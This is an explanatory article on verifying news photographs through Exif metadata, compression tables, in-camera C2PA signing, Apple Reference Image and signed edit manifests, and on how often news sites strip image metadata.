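3. Compare the thumbnail and the compression settings with those of the camera named in the file. Some editing programs crop the main picture and leave the old thumbnail in place, so the thumbnail may still show what the crop removed.
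4. Look for traces of editing software. The Software tag often names the last program that saved the file. According to *A Forensic Methodology for Detecting Image Manipulations* (2023), many phone editing apps leave such a signature. Missing maker notes are another sign.

The compression settings in step 3 are tables of numbers that JPEG software uses to round off detail in a picture. The software splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and turns each block into 64 numbers that describe coarse and fine detail. It then divides each number by an entry in a table and rounds the result. With a table entry of 10, a value of 37 becomes 3.7, rounds to 4 and comes back as 40 when someone opens the picture. The file includes the tables so that other programs can reverse the division. Cameras and editing programs use different tables, so a picture with Photoshop's tables didn't come straight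 from a Nikon camera.

Mismatched quantization tables don't show what someone edited, and saving a picture again without changes also replaces the tables. Social networks recompress pictures too, and *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016) used the tables, with other clues, to work out which network a picture had passed through.

Dates inside a file are usually more informative than the date a computer displays beside its name, because copying the file can change the displayed date. *The Metadata Anonymization Toolkit* (2012) examines a picture with a displayed date of March 2012 and metadata that records an edit in June 2009. The software tag names Photoshop CS3, which came out in 2007, so the 2009 date is at least possible, but an edit date before the program's release would need explaining.

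### A worked example

Suppose a freelancer based in London offers a picture desk a photograph of a march outside the Greek parliament in Athens, taken at about five in the afternoon on Saturday 10 October 2026. The freelancer says the file is the original JPEG from the camera. The march and the values below are invented.

| Field | Value | Compared with the freelancer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Make and model | Nikon Z9 | Agrees |
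| Serial number | 6012345 | Agrees with the freelancer's earlier pictures |
| Size | 8,256 × 5,504 | Agrees: the camera's full frame |
| Exposure | 1/500 s, f/5.6, ISO 100 | Agrees: suits low sun |
| Time of exposure | 15:02:11 | Two hours too early |
| Time zone | +01:00 | Explains the two hours |
| GPS | None | Neutral: many photographers switch it off for safety |
| Caption | "Marchers outside parliament, Athens, 10 October 2026" | Agrees |
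| Digital Source Type | `digitalCapture` | Agrees |
| Software | Adobe Photoshop 27.0 | Disagrees with "the camera's own JPEG" |
| Last modified | 17:48:30, +03:00 | Disagrees: 46 minutes after the exposure |
| Maker notes | None | Disagrees: the camera would have written them |
| Thumbnail | 160 × 107, no black bars | Disagrees: the camera adds bars to reach 160 × 120 |
| Compression tables | Photoshop's | Disagrees |

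The camera's clock was on London time, which is two hours behind Athens. If the time-zone tag were missing, the checker could test this explanation with the sun. Its height above the horizon, h, depends on the latitude φ, the sun's position north or south of the equator that day δ, and the hour angle H, which grows by 15 degrees for every hour after the sun's highest point:

sin h = sin φ × sin δ + cos φ × cos δ × cos H

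In Athens φ is 38.0°. On 10 October δ is −6.8°, and the sun is highest at about 13:12 local time.

- 17:02 is 3 hours 50 minutes later, so H = 57.5° and sin h = −0.073 + 0.420 = 0.347, which gives h ≈ 20°
- 15:02 is 1 hour 50 minutes later, so H = 27.5° and sin h = −0.073 + 0.694 = 0.621, which gives h ≈ 38°

With the sun 20° above the horizon, an upright pole casts a shadow about 2.7 times its height on flat ground. At 38°, the shadow is about 1.3 times its height. The checker can see that difference without precise measurement if the picture includes a lamp post and its whole shadow. Long shadows would support the freelancer's account, but hard shadows of any length would contradict it if weather stations in Athens had recorded thick cloud all afternoon.

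The exposure settings can also be checked against the light in the scene, though this test is rougher. Photographers combine shutter speed and aperture into an exposure value, log₂(aperture² ÷ shutter time). For f/5.6 and 1/500 second, this is log₂(5.6² × 500) ≈ 14. Full midday sun needs about 15 and an overcast sky about 12. A lamp-lit street at night needs about 8, so at these settings it would be underexposed by six steps, a factor of 64.

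The last five rows all result from somebody saving the picture in Photoshop, so the checker should count them as one disagreement. The freelancer may have opened the file only to add the caption. The desk should ask for the raw file and the frames on either side. If the raw file matches the JPEG apart from ordinary toning, the freelancer only described the file wrongly. If the freelancer can't produce any earlier file, the desk should hold the picture until somebody else's photographs of the march confirm it.

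### Why agreement proves little

These fields are easy to forge because nobody signs them. ExifTool can copy every field from a genuine photograph to another file with one command. Fomin's *Introducing IPTC's New Guidance on Photo and Video Metadata Editing* describes IPTC's guide to writing its fields, including Digital Source Type, and a forger can follow the same instructions to mark a generated picture as a camera capture. Free JPEG software can also save a picture with any compression tables the user supplies. A careful forger can measure the shadows in a generated scene and choose a capture time that matches them.

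A forger's file may well have more consistent metadata than a freelancer's, because real photographers forget to reset their camera clocks and open files in whatever program is handy. The value of a check therefore depends on how many forgers take care to make theirs consistent. Suppose a news desk receives 1,000 disputed pictures, 100 of them fake, and 90% of the genuine files have no unexplained disagreement in their metadata.

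- If half the forgers make their fields consistent, 810 genuine files and 50 fakes pass. The fakes are then 5.8% of those that pass, down from 10%. Among the 140 that fail, 50 are fake, or 36%.
- If 90% of the forgers do so, 810 genuine files and 90 fakes pass. The fakes are 10% of those that pass and also 10% of those that fail, so the check has told the desk nothing.

Even in the first case, most files that fail are genuine. A flat backup battery can reset a camera's clock to a factory date, and a photo app can rewrite the tags when it exports a picture. It is therefore better to ask the photographer about a disagreement than to make an accusation.

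Metadata checks are most useful against people who never thought about metadata, such as someone who passes off an old photograph as new. The old capture date is good evidence in that case, because few people would forge a date that exposes them. Signatures made inside the camera are meant to make the other fields similarly good evidence.

### How much survives on news sites

Readers can't do any of this if the news site has deleted the fields. The French company IMATAG, which sells invisible watermarks for tracking pictures and so profits from concern about lost metadata, analysed about 120,000 images from 23 large news organisations in Europe and North America. Pickerell (2018), in *No Credit On 97% Of Images Newspapers Publish Online*, reported that only 3% had a credit or copyright notice. Metadata survived on 84% of *Der Spiegel*'s images, 64% of *Le Monde*'s and none of those from *The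 New York Times*, *Wired* or *USA Today*. The 3% figure is hard to reconcile with six publishers keeping metadata on at least 43% of their images, unless most of what survived wasn't a credit. However, IPTC also found in later counts that most news pictures carry no metadata.

IPTC began a monthly scan called Metawatch in 2026. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that the crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each publisher, downloads the main picture from each and reads it with ExifTool. It compares the results for September 2026 with another IMATAG count from 2018:

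| Editorial images | IMATAG, 2018 | Metawatch, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No embedded metadata | 80% | 89.3% |
| Some metadata, but no credit or copyright | 12% | 3.0% |
| Credit or copyright | 8% | 7.7% |

The two counts cover different publishers, so the nine-point rise in bare images is only a rough guide. Publishers that appear in both IMATAG's 2019 update and Metawatch give a better comparison. IMATAG measured every picture wider than 400 pixels, while Metawatch measures only main pictures, which are the most likely to carry an agency's credit. This biases the 2026 results upward, so the falls are more reliable than most of the rises. Between 2019 and 2026, the share of images with a credit fell from 31% to zero at *The Washington Post*, from 40% to zero at Huffington Post UK, and from 3% to zero at *The Guardian*.

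Some publishers improved. The French business paper *Les Echos* went from 6% in 2019 to 80% in September 2026, and 80% of its pictures still had IPTC fields in the November scan. The *Chicago Tribune* had none from June to August 2026, then 47% in September and 65% in November. But improvements don't always last. IPTC called *USA Today* the clearest success, with 95% in September. *USA Today* isn't among the publishers scoring above zero in *All sites*, IPTC's November list, either because its pictures lost the fields or because the crawler couldn't read the site. Politico dropped from 83% with a credit to 5% with any IPTC field. With about 20 pictures per publisher, a single change to a website's software could produce swings like these.

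The November scan in IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) covered 7,350 images from 477 publishers. IPTC fields survived on 9.9% of the images, and 377 publishers had none. The German newspaper *taz* kept them on all 20 of its images. The crawler may receive different files from the ones readers see, and the results don't show whether software deleted a field or nobody filled it in. Since agencies routinely fill in these fields, deletion is the more likely cause of missing fields in most agency pictures.

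Even where some metadata survives, the caption may not. IPTC's *Per-field breakdown* of one scan found a creator's name on 7.1% of images and a caption on 4.4%. None had any of the new AI fields. IPTC's *Digital Source Type* count found only 20 pictures with that field filled in. Of these, 14 were marked as camera captures, one was marked as AI-generated, and the rest were marked as AI edits or had unrecognised values. For now, a reader can't infer anything from the field's absence in a news picture.

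### Finding where the fields disappear

Secretan asked news sites' technical directors why they deleted metadata. They conceded that there was hardly any technical reason, and one attributed the practice to ignorance or, worse, negligence. It dates from when connections were slow and files had to be kept small. *The New York Times* said instead that it deleted metadata to protect its journalists.

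IPTC's *CDN analysis* suggests that delivery networks, the companies whose servers send a site's pictures to readers, are a minor cause of metadata loss, although they are often blamed because many of them shrink pictures on the way. IPTC fields survived on 4.8% of images sent through Fastly and 7.4% of those sent through Cloudflare, but on only 12.8% of images sent through no network. If images on every network had kept their fields at that last rate, the overall share would have risen only from 9.9% to 12.8%. This is an estimate, because the publishers using each network differ, but most of the loss seems to happen earlier, inside the newsroom's own systems.

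Armstrong (2025), in *Building Trust in the AI Era*, reported that metadata at the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada often disappeared or became unreliable after passing through its picture archive, and again on publication, when delivery networks resized the pictures. CBC planned to replace both the archive and its publishing system and to require the new ones to preserve metadata. In November 2026, Metawatch still found no IPTC fields on any of the 19 pictures it took from CBC News.

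A newsroom can find its own losses with one test picture:

1. Fill in every IPTC field with distinctive text and keep the camera's Exif data.
2. Send the picture along the normal route, saving a copy after the archive, after the editing program, after the publishing system and from the public page.
3. Run ExifTool on each copy and find the first one with a field missing.
4. Change that system's settings or ask its vendor to, then repeat the test after every software update.

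Developers can sometimes preserve metadata by changing one line of code. ImageMagick, a common program for resizing pictures, keeps metadata unless the developer adds the option `-strip`. Sharp, another popular one, discards it unless the developer asks to keep it. Delivery networks have their own metadata settings, and Cloudflare's image service has added support for signed provenance records, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Cloudflare becomes the first major content delivery network to implement Content Credentials*.

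A newsroom can choose which metadata fields to keep on the public copy, such as creator, credit, caption, copyright, capture time, camera model and Digital Source Type, and have its software remove the rest, including GPS coordinates and serial numbers. This would address concerns about protecting journalists, as long as an editor can also withhold their names.

Those fields take up perhaps 2 kilobytes, about 1% of a 200-kilobyte picture. Over ten million views, they add 20 gigabytes of data transfer, which costs $1.80 at 9 cents per gigabyte. The same text would make a 4-kilobyte thumbnail 50% larger, so IPTC accepts that sites may remove the fields from their smallest images but asks them to keep the fields on the large main picture.

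Deleting all metadata can also remove a label that an illustrator or stock agency added to mark a picture as AI-generated. A publisher's resizing software can erase the label before any reader or search engine sees it. IPTC (2024) welcomed a notice in which Google told online shops not to strip metadata, particularly Digital Source Type, from their product pictures, and noted its own years of asking website publishers to do the same.

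## Signing the picture in the camera

Exif data are easy to forge because nothing in the file ties them to the camera that supposedly wrote them. A camera can create that tie by using its own secret key to sign the pixels together with the time, model and settings as it records the picture. To put a false date into such a file, a forger has to steal the key or get the camera to sign something false.

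Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* calls such a record a "birth certificate", which is a fair description because the record covers only the moment the file is created.

### Putting the key inside the camera

The archive trial that Reuters, Canon and the Starling Lab ran in Ukraine in 2023 was also an early test of a signing camera. Simon explains that in a previous project the lab had relied on a phone linked to the camera by Wi-Fi. Congested networks broke the link, and the camera couldn't send pictures to the newsroom while it was connected to the phone. So the partners spent three years modifying the firmware (built-in software) of Canon's EOS R3. The six prototypes each had a different secret key. The camera hashed the pixels and the Exif data together and signed the result before writing the file to its memory card. It then sent the picture straight to Reuters.

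The prototype could sign only single shots, which is a limitation because a burst of neighbouring frames is hard to forge. Photoshop caused another problem because it couldn't add a C2PA record and export its own list of changes at the same time. The website for checking records also misread large numbers until Adobe helped to fix it.

The prototype's signing key was part of its firmware, so an attacker who copied the firmware and found the key could sign any picture as that camera, including an AI-generated one. A separate security chip is safer. According to Oakley's *These are the best C2PA cameras that add Content Credentials*, Leica signs with a dedicated chip, while many other makers sign in software.

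*The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026), a proposal for a rival system, assumes that extracting a key from a certified security chip costs more than $100,000 per camera. Nobody has measured this. If the figure is roughly right, it would deter hoaxers but not governments. A government would have to pay only once, because a stolen key can sign any number of fakes until somebody notices.

### Cameras that attach Content Credentials

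Most signing cameras follow the C2PA standard. After turning the sensor's readings into a finished picture, the camera attaches a manifest, a signed record of the time, equipment and settings that is tied to the picture by the picture's hash. Anyone who receives the file can open it in a program that checks the signature and looks up who issued the camera's certificate. For Leica's cameras, that program can be a public inspection website or the company's FOTOS app, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Content Credentials arrives in the SL3-S camera, Leica’s most versatile full-frame system*.

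The certificate issuer has to be on a list that the program accepts. C2PA (2025) publishes an official list, which is open to any certificate issuer that meets the coalition's requirements. *Apple Reference Image -v- C2PA* (Busschots, 2026) explains that a camera maker uses certificates to tie a camera to its factory, and a news organisation uses them to tie the camera to one of its photographers. An agency can therefore vouch for a picture from the moment of capture.

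These cameras have been slow to arrive. Adobe announced in 2022 that Leica and Nikon would build the technology into cameras, and Leica's M11-P was the first to go on sale. Canon promised support in July 2024, when it launched the EOS R1 and R5 Mark II. A year later, Canon offered it only to registered news agencies, according to the company's *EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II* (2025). Canon's American branch then removed the feature from its firmware notes and called it "not intended", according to RedShark News' *Canon adds C2PA compliance, rolls out firmware for nine cameras*. The feature went on sale in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026.

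Most of the entries below come from Oakley's list of July 2026. ProVideo Coalition named the Sony video cameras.

| Maker | Models include | What the photographer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leica | M11-P, M11-D, SL3-S, SL3-P, Q3 Monochrom | Nothing extra to buy |
| Sony | Alpha 1 II, Alpha 9 III, FX3, FX30, PXW-Z300 | Compatible firmware; a basic certificate comes with the camera, but the newsroom licence costs extra |
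| Canon | EOS R1, EOS R5 Mark II | Paid activation, where Canon offers it |
| Fujifilm | X-T50, GFX100S II | Current firmware; the feature is free |
| Nikon | Z6 III | Unavailable: Nikon suspended its service in September 2025 |
| Google | Pixel 10 | Nothing; the phone's camera app signs automatically |

Nikon stopped its picture-signing service after a flaw was found in how its cameras signed pictures, and had not restored it by May 2026. Sony opened its video authenticity service for news organisations and broadcasters in October 2025. The service supported five cameras at launch, and Sony planned to add four more by 2026 (Sony, 2025).

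Freelancers are the photographers most likely to lack in-camera signing. Canon's system is for organisations that can pay for it, and Sony's newsroom licence is a paid upgrade. Freelancers also take many of the pictures from dangerous places that people are quickest to call fake, and an agency that buys those pictures can't add a capture signature afterwards.

According to Canon (2026), which sells the cameras, Reuters tried both models before the 2026 launch and found that they reliably generated signed records. This finding is only about the cameras, and the newsroom's software may still delete the records.

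Canon's announcement also warns in its small print that the capture time comes from the camera's own clock, so Canon doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. The signature stops anyone changing the date later, but if the clock was wrong, the signed date will be wrong too.

Suppose somebody wants to make it look as if nobody came to Friday's demonstration. On Wednesday they set the camera's clock two days ahead and photograph the empty square. On Friday evening they send a newsroom the file, which has Friday's date and a valid signature. Canon's service can add a timestamp from an independent authority, but this proves only that the file existed by Friday evening, not that the photo was taken that day.

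### Apple's digital negative

Apple took a different approach with Apple Reference Image, a camera mode that it introduced in September 2026. Its security and camera teams argue that existing systems sign too late, because the data have passed through a lot of software by the time a phone has a finished picture to sign (Apple, 2026). An attacker who controls that software can alter the picture before it is signed, and an attacker with access to the connection from the sensor can feed in false pixels.

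Signing the raw readings doesn't solve the problem by itself, because they aren't a viewable picture until some program has processed them, and a checker then has to trust that program. Apple therefore signs the raw data in the sensor and does the processing on servers whose software outsiders can inspect. The steps are:

1. The photographer switches the feature on in the phone's camera settings and selects Reference mode before taking the picture. It is off by default, and 9to5Mac notes that an ordinary photo can't be authenticated later.
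2. The sensor restarts in a special mode and signs the pixel data immediately after the exposure. In this mode the sensor's own firmware can't modify the data. Each sensor generated its key on the factory line and never releases the secret half, explains Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*.
3. The phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs the few details that come from elsewhere in the phone, such as the focal length and the limits of any digital zoom.
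4. The phone adds two timestamps from Apple's time service, one from before the exposure and one from after it.
5. The phone stores all this as a "digital negative" beside the normal photo, which the photographer can edit as usual.
6. If the photographer chooses to develop the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that Apple built to process personal data without being able to see them. They check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone. They also score how closely the data resemble the output of a real sensor. Then they fill in the missing colours, adjust the tones and compress the result to a JPEG.
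7. Apple's signing service signs the JPEG, which is now the reference image. The signature combines a conventional method with one designed to resist quantum computers, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *«Apple Reference Image»*.

The Photos app can then show the reference image next to the edited photo. If someone erased a bystander while editing, the reference image still shows that person.

The two timestamps establish the earliest and latest times at which the picture could have been taken. About every 15 minutes, on average, the phone collects a fresh token from Apple's time service and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs the token together with the pixels. Nobody could have had the token before Apple issued it, so the exposure must have come later. After the exposure, the phone requests another timestamp, which shows that the signed data existed by then. If the phone collected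 its last token at 13:52, took the picture at 14:03 and received the second timestamp at 14:04, a checker can tell that the exposure fell within those 12 minutes without relying on the phone's own clock.

This would expose the photograph of the empty square. The person could keep the phone offline from Wednesday to Friday, but a checker would then see a time window covering all three days. But an honest photographer working through an internet shutdown would get the same wide window, so it is a reason to ask questions, not a sign of fraud. Rechsteiner reports that if Apple's servers can't verify the earlier timestamp, they start the window at 31 March 2026, because the feature didn't exist before then.

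Apple can also withdraw its signature later, from a single picture or from everything that one sensor has taken. Gregory explains that Apple might spot a problem when a series of pictures from one camera drifts too far from what Apple's sensors should physically produce, and can then revoke them all. Phones and computers check revocation against a list stored on the device, so Apple doesn't learn which picture somebody is looking at.

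For now, only the main cameras of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max have the sensor needed to take reference images. The feature was not available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). iPhone 18 Pro owners in the European Union couldn't take reference images at launch either, although people there could develop and view them. Like any signed capture, a reference image can't show whether somebody staged the scene (iClarified, 2026).

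### How the two designs compare

| | C2PA cameras | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| What the device signs | The finished picture and its metadata | The raw sensor data; Apple signs the developed JPEG |
| Capture time | Usually the camera's clock | A window between two timestamps |
| Whom a checker has to trust | The camera maker, the certificate issuer and the maker of any editing program | Apple, at every step |
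| What the signature reveals | Depends on the certificate: a device, an organisation or a person | Nothing about the photographer; every image has the same Apple signature |
| Later edits | Other programs can add signed entries | The reference image never changes; the edited photo is separate |
| Outside checking | A published standard with various checking programs | Outsiders can inspect the server software, but not the fraud model |

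Apple has the stronger argument about when to sign. Gregory, who works for the human rights group WITNESS and spent years building and evaluating trustworthy camera apps, calls Apple's method the most reliable way yet to show that a photo reflects reality. Apple briefed Gregory before the launch, but Gregory gives specific reasons for the praise. The signature begins in the sensor, doesn't require the photographer's location, and either passes verification or fails.

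The advantage is probably smaller for a press camera than for a phone, because a press camera runs only its maker's firmware, while a phone runs hundreds of programs from different companies and attracts skilled attackers. But Nikon's case shows that a camera can sign a picture it shouldn't even when no one has attacked its sensor.

#### Anonymity

Apple's other main complaint about C2PA systems is that photographers or institutions have to vouch for pictures with their own credentials. Apple's paper argues that this puts photographers in conflict zones in a difficult position, and that nobody should have to give up anonymity to prove that an image is authentic. Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, retells a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary film-maker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA,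 and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it, so the software could reveal her as the source even though she never used AI.

This problem is avoidable under C2PA, though. Google designed the Pixel 10 to use a new signing key for every photo, so outsiders can't match two pictures by their certificates. The problem remains for cameras that sign with a fixed key and for programs that ask for a name.

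Apple's own anonymity has limits. Apple promises that outsiders can't tell whether two reference images came from the same phone. That promise covers the finished image and not the negative. Apple's instructions, which a commenter quotes under Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, warn that a Reference mode photo shared before development may contain the phone's serial number. It may also contain the full frame, even if the photographer zoomed in. (Schneier's own summary states that the system can show that several images came from one iPhone. Another commenter pointed out that Apple's paper promises the reverse.)

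Apple also keeps a private record of which sensor took which image, which it needs to revoke a sensor's pictures. It never has access to the pictures, but a government that already has one might order Apple to identify the phone that took it. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Unless Apple's processing removes the sensor's fixed pattern from the pixels, an analyst with enough reference images could also use that pattern to link pictures from the same sensor. A photographer hiding from a capable state shouldn't rely on the signature alone to stay anonymous.

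#### Trusting Apple

A commenter on Schneier's post correctly remarked that Apple had simply replaced the photographer as the one who vouches for the picture. Apple makes the sensor and the security chip, runs the time service and the servers, signs the result and decides what to revoke.

Apple's answer is that outsiders can check the most important part, the software that develops the negatives. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes its statement that experts can examine this software, and Apple records every version in a public log. This invitation is useful because people do accept it. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) reported that one of the security company's researchers had earned $150,000 from Apple for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. The flaw predates Reference Image, and there is no sign that anybody used it to alter a picture, but it shows that the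 servers can have serious flaws.

An outside auditor has also examined the controls on the system that sets up these servers. The report, published by Apple (2026), covers the year to 30 April 2026, before the feature launched.

Nobody outside Apple can inspect the model that scores the sensor data. Gregory finds the secrecy defensible because publishing the model would help forgers beat it, just as a bank doesn't publish its fraud rules. But the score is probabilistic, so a false alarm could leave every picture from a photographer's phone without a signature, and the secrecy would make it hard to find out why. Gregory adds that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether the scoring looks for photographs of screens. According to Oakley, Sony's cameras add depth data to their records for that purpose.

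Another commenter on Schneier's post worried that an opponent could break into a journalist's phone, or claim to have done so, and get all its pictures revoked. Revocation wouldn't delete the pictures or the newsroom's other evidence, but it would give the journalist's critics a ready argument. Apple says it needs this power because no security system is perfect, which is a good reason. C2PA systems need something similar when a key leaks. In Apple's system, though, Apple alone makes the decision, so it ought to publish its reasons whenever it revokes a sensor.

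Ryan objects to any company controlling authentication, because its commercial interests may conflict with the public's. Under Ryan's proposed Birthmark Standard, press freedom groups and fact-checking networks would run a shared ledger of picture hashes. A camera maker would confirm that a real camera had produced a picture without seeing the picture itself. Groups of at least 1,000 cameras would share the keys that hide each camera's identity. Ryan has built only a prototype, from a Raspberry Pi hobby computer and a camera sensor. No camera maker appears to have adopted the system, which can't confirm any picture without a maker's help.

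Some critics wanted Apple to use the existing standard, C2PA. Busschots initially agreed, but after studying the design he decided that Apple had solved a slightly different problem well. The critics still have a point about the last step. Apple's objections to C2PA concern when the signing happens and whose name appears, and neither seems to stop Apple from also attaching a C2PA record, signed by Apple, to the finished JPEG. Readers without Apple devices could then check that record with existing programs.

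### What a newsroom can publish

A C2PA camera gives the newsroom a full-size original that it can publish online unaltered. A reader on any computer can download the file and check that it has not changed since the camera signed it. The certificate can include the agency's name, which suits an organisation that wants credit for its pictures and is willing to answer for them. Before the assignment, someone has to update the firmware, pay for any licence and switch on signing. After the shoot, the desk should save a copy of the signed file before any other software opens it.

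An iPhone 18 Pro produces something very close to what the proposal asks for, an untouched picture to publish next to the edited one. Readers can compare the two without understanding signatures. But to check the signature, they have to view the reference image on an Apple device with this year's software. Apple (2026) has opened its viewing tools to other developers, but only on its own systems. For readers on Android or Windows, the outlet could post an ordinary copy, which would show the whole scene but prove nothing about where it came from.

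The newsroom also has to save the negative, which holds the raw data that an independent analyst would want if somebody challenged the picture a year later. Once a photographer develops the negative, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days, so a staff photographer should copy it to the newsroom's archive the same day. The newsroom can publish the negative's hash with the story and keep the file private, since the file may identify the phone.

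An anonymous source should instead develop the picture first and send only the finished reference image. This leaves the newsroom with less evidence. If the source sends seven reference images taken a second apart, their signatures don't show that they came from one phone, because Apple designed the signatures not to reveal this. An editor who needs that assurance has to ask for the negatives, and the source has to decide whether to trust the editor with a serial number.

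## Recording the edits between capture and publication

A camera's signature covers one exact file, so it stops matching as soon as an editor crops the picture and saves it. Picture desks change nearly every photograph they publish, so readers would almost never see a valid signature if only cameras signed files.

Under the C2PA standard, each program that changes a picture writes a new manifest, a signed record that identifies the file the program started from, and copies the earlier manifests into the new file. A published copy can therefore contain a chain of manifests leading back to the camera, even though it has lost 98% of the original pixels.

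### What a manifest contains

As C2PA (2026) sets it out in version 2.3 of the standard, a program builds a manifest from these parts, in roughly this order:

1. **Actions.** The program lists what it did, such as cropping or adjusting colour. The list has to begin with how the picture got there: either the program created it or somebody opened an existing file. The standard calls each such statement an assertion.
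2. **The source file.** If somebody opened an existing file, another assertion identifies it and gives its relationship to the new one. A photograph that an editor opens, crops and saves is the "parent" of the result. Pictures that an editor combines into a montage are "components".
3. **A hash of the new file.** The program leaves out the space reserved for the manifest, because a file can't contain its own hash. It can leave out other parts too, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the standard for allowing this, since a checker won't notice changes there.
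4. **The claim.** This is a short list of all the assertions with a hash of each, plus the name of the program that made them.
5. **The signature and certificate.** The program signs the claim with a secret key and attaches the matching certificate. Because the claim contains the hashes of the assertions, and one assertion contains the hash of the file, this one signature protects everything.
6. **The timestamp.** An independent authority signs the time at which it received the signature. Certificates expire, so a checker ten years later needs evidence that the signing happened while the certificate was still good.

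The claim also separates statements the signer vouches for ("created") from those the program collected from elsewhere ("gathered"). If an editor types in a place name, the program should list it as gathered, and the signer isn't answerable for it. The hash can cover the GPS coordinates in a photograph's Exif data, so that nobody can change them later without detection, but the signer vouches for the location only if the program also copies it into a created assertion. If a viewing page ignored this difference, a place name typed by an editor would look like a location recorded by the camera.

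### One picture, three manifests

Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a Canon EOS R5 Mark II that has signing switched on, and sends the JPEG to the photo desk. An editor opens it in Photoshop, crops it to 60% of its area, lightens the shadows and exports it. The outlet's publishing tool then makes a copy for the web page.

- camera file: 8,192 × 5,464 = 44,761,088 pixels
- cropped file: 6,345 × 4,232 = 26,852,040 pixels, or 60% of the original
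- web copy: 1,200 × 800 = 960,000 pixels, or 2.1% of the original

The web copy contains three manifests:

| | Who signs | Actions | Source file | File that the hash covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest 1 | The camera | Created, by digital capture | None | The camera's JPEG |
| Manifest 2 | Photoshop | Opened, cropped, adjusted tones | The camera's JPEG, as parent | The cropped JPEG |
| Manifest 3 | The publishing tool | Opened, resized | The cropped JPEG, as parent | The web copy |

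Photoshop writes one manifest when the editor exports the picture, not one for each adjustment. In its guidance for developers, C2PA recommends signing only at significant moments, such as capture and export, because signing takes work and a checker has to go through every manifest in the chain.

C2PA's *FAQs* put the extra data at some kilobytes for a typical file and call it negligible. It is negligible for a 20-megabyte original, but the three manifests would make a 200-kilobyte web copy 22% larger if each took up 15 kilobytes, and a manifest that includes a thumbnail can easily be bigger than 15 kilobytes. Programs can compress the manifests, or keep them on a server and leave only a link in the file.

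### What the validator checks

A reader who opens the web copy in a validator sets off a series of checks, which the specification gives in this order:

1. Find the active manifest, which is the last one in the chain (manifest 3).
2. Read its claim and confirm that nothing required is missing.
3. Test the signature with the public key in the certificate, and see whether the certificate comes from an issuer on a trust list.
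4. Check the timestamp.
5. Check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.
6. Compute the hash of each assertion again and compare it with the hash in the claim.
7. Go back through the source files' manifests.
8. Compute the hash of the web copy and compare it with the hash in manifest 3.

If someone darkens a face in the web copy, step 8 fails. If someone deletes "cropped" from Photoshop's list of actions, the list no longer matches its hash in the claim. They could update the hash too, but then the signature would fail, and only Photoshop's key could make a new one.

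The last step works only for the web copy. The validator can confirm that a Canon camera signed a claim containing a certain hash, but it can't tell whether that hash belongs to this photograph, because it doesn't have the camera's 45-megapixel file. According to C2PA's FAQs, a full check of a source file requires the file itself. Without it, the validator can establish only that an earlier program reported checking it. A dishonest program could take a genuine camera manifest from a picture of the sky and list it as the parent of an AI-generated image of a riot.

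Publishing the original file closes this gap. A reader's validator can hash the original, match it to manifest 1 and confirm the camera's signature. The reader can then compare the two pictures and see that one is a crop of the other. The chain of manifests is still needed because it records who made the crop, which the original doesn't.

A simpler but partial substitute is a thumbnail of the full frame, which the camera can put in its manifest and protect with its signature. If the thumbnail survives to publication, a reader can compare it with the cropped picture and quickly see whether the scene has been replaced, for example with a riot. A thumbnail is too small to settle a dispute about a hand or a face. It also reveals what the editor cropped out, even if the crop was meant to remove it from view.

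### Whose word each signature carries

In *C2PA and Media Provenance updates*, IPTC managing director Quinn (2025) writes that C2PA removed the identities of people and organisations from its core standard in January 2024. The main signature on a manifest now belongs to the tool that made the manifest, regardless of who was using the tool.

In the example, Canon vouches in manifest 1 that one of its cameras recorded the file. In manifest 2, Adobe vouches that Photoshop opened that file and made the listed changes. Whoever built the publishing tool vouches for manifest 3. The newspaper itself has not yet vouched for anything, though a reader might understandably assume it had.

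The newspaper identifies itself with a second signature inside manifest 3, called an identity assertion. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines this as a way for a named person or organisation to document its role in making a file. The newspaper signs with its own certificate, and the signature can also cover the caption, credit and other editorial fields. Kaptur (2026), a site about the picture business, reports that a draft statement for the music, entertainment, advertising and news industries at an IPTC meeting in Toronto in April 2026 described the C2PA signature as insufficient without this second one.

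The publisher's signature shows that the outlet vouches for the file, not that a camera took the picture. If a reader emails the outlet an AI-generated photograph of a flooded high street and the desk believes it is real, the outlet can crop, caption and sign it, and every check in the list above will pass. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature ties statements to a key and shows that nobody has changed them since signing, but doesn't make them true.

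When someone calls a news photograph AI-generated, manifest 1 is the relevant part of the chain. Without it, viewers have only the outlet's reputation to rely on, backed by a signature that can travel with the file. That signature is still useful on social media, where an impostor can copy a logo in seconds but can't sign with the outlet's key. It also makes it hard for the outlet to disown a picture later.

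### What a newsroom has to decide and buy

A newsroom can build its own signing tool and get it approved, or buy an approved tool and add its own identity signature. IPTC (2026) recommends buying one. The C2PA conformance programme, which is quite new, approves the tools in both cases.

#### The conformance programme

Until the end of 2025, checking tools relied on an interim trust list that the Content Authenticity Initiative ran. According to Kaptur, signers could join it by doing little more than emailing in a certificate, which was convenient for experiments but gave readers little reason to trust the signers. C2PA planned to freeze the list on 1 January 2026, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* describes its replacement. The official list contains certificate issuers, which may give signing certificates only to products that have passed the programme. A separate list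 covers timestamp authorities.

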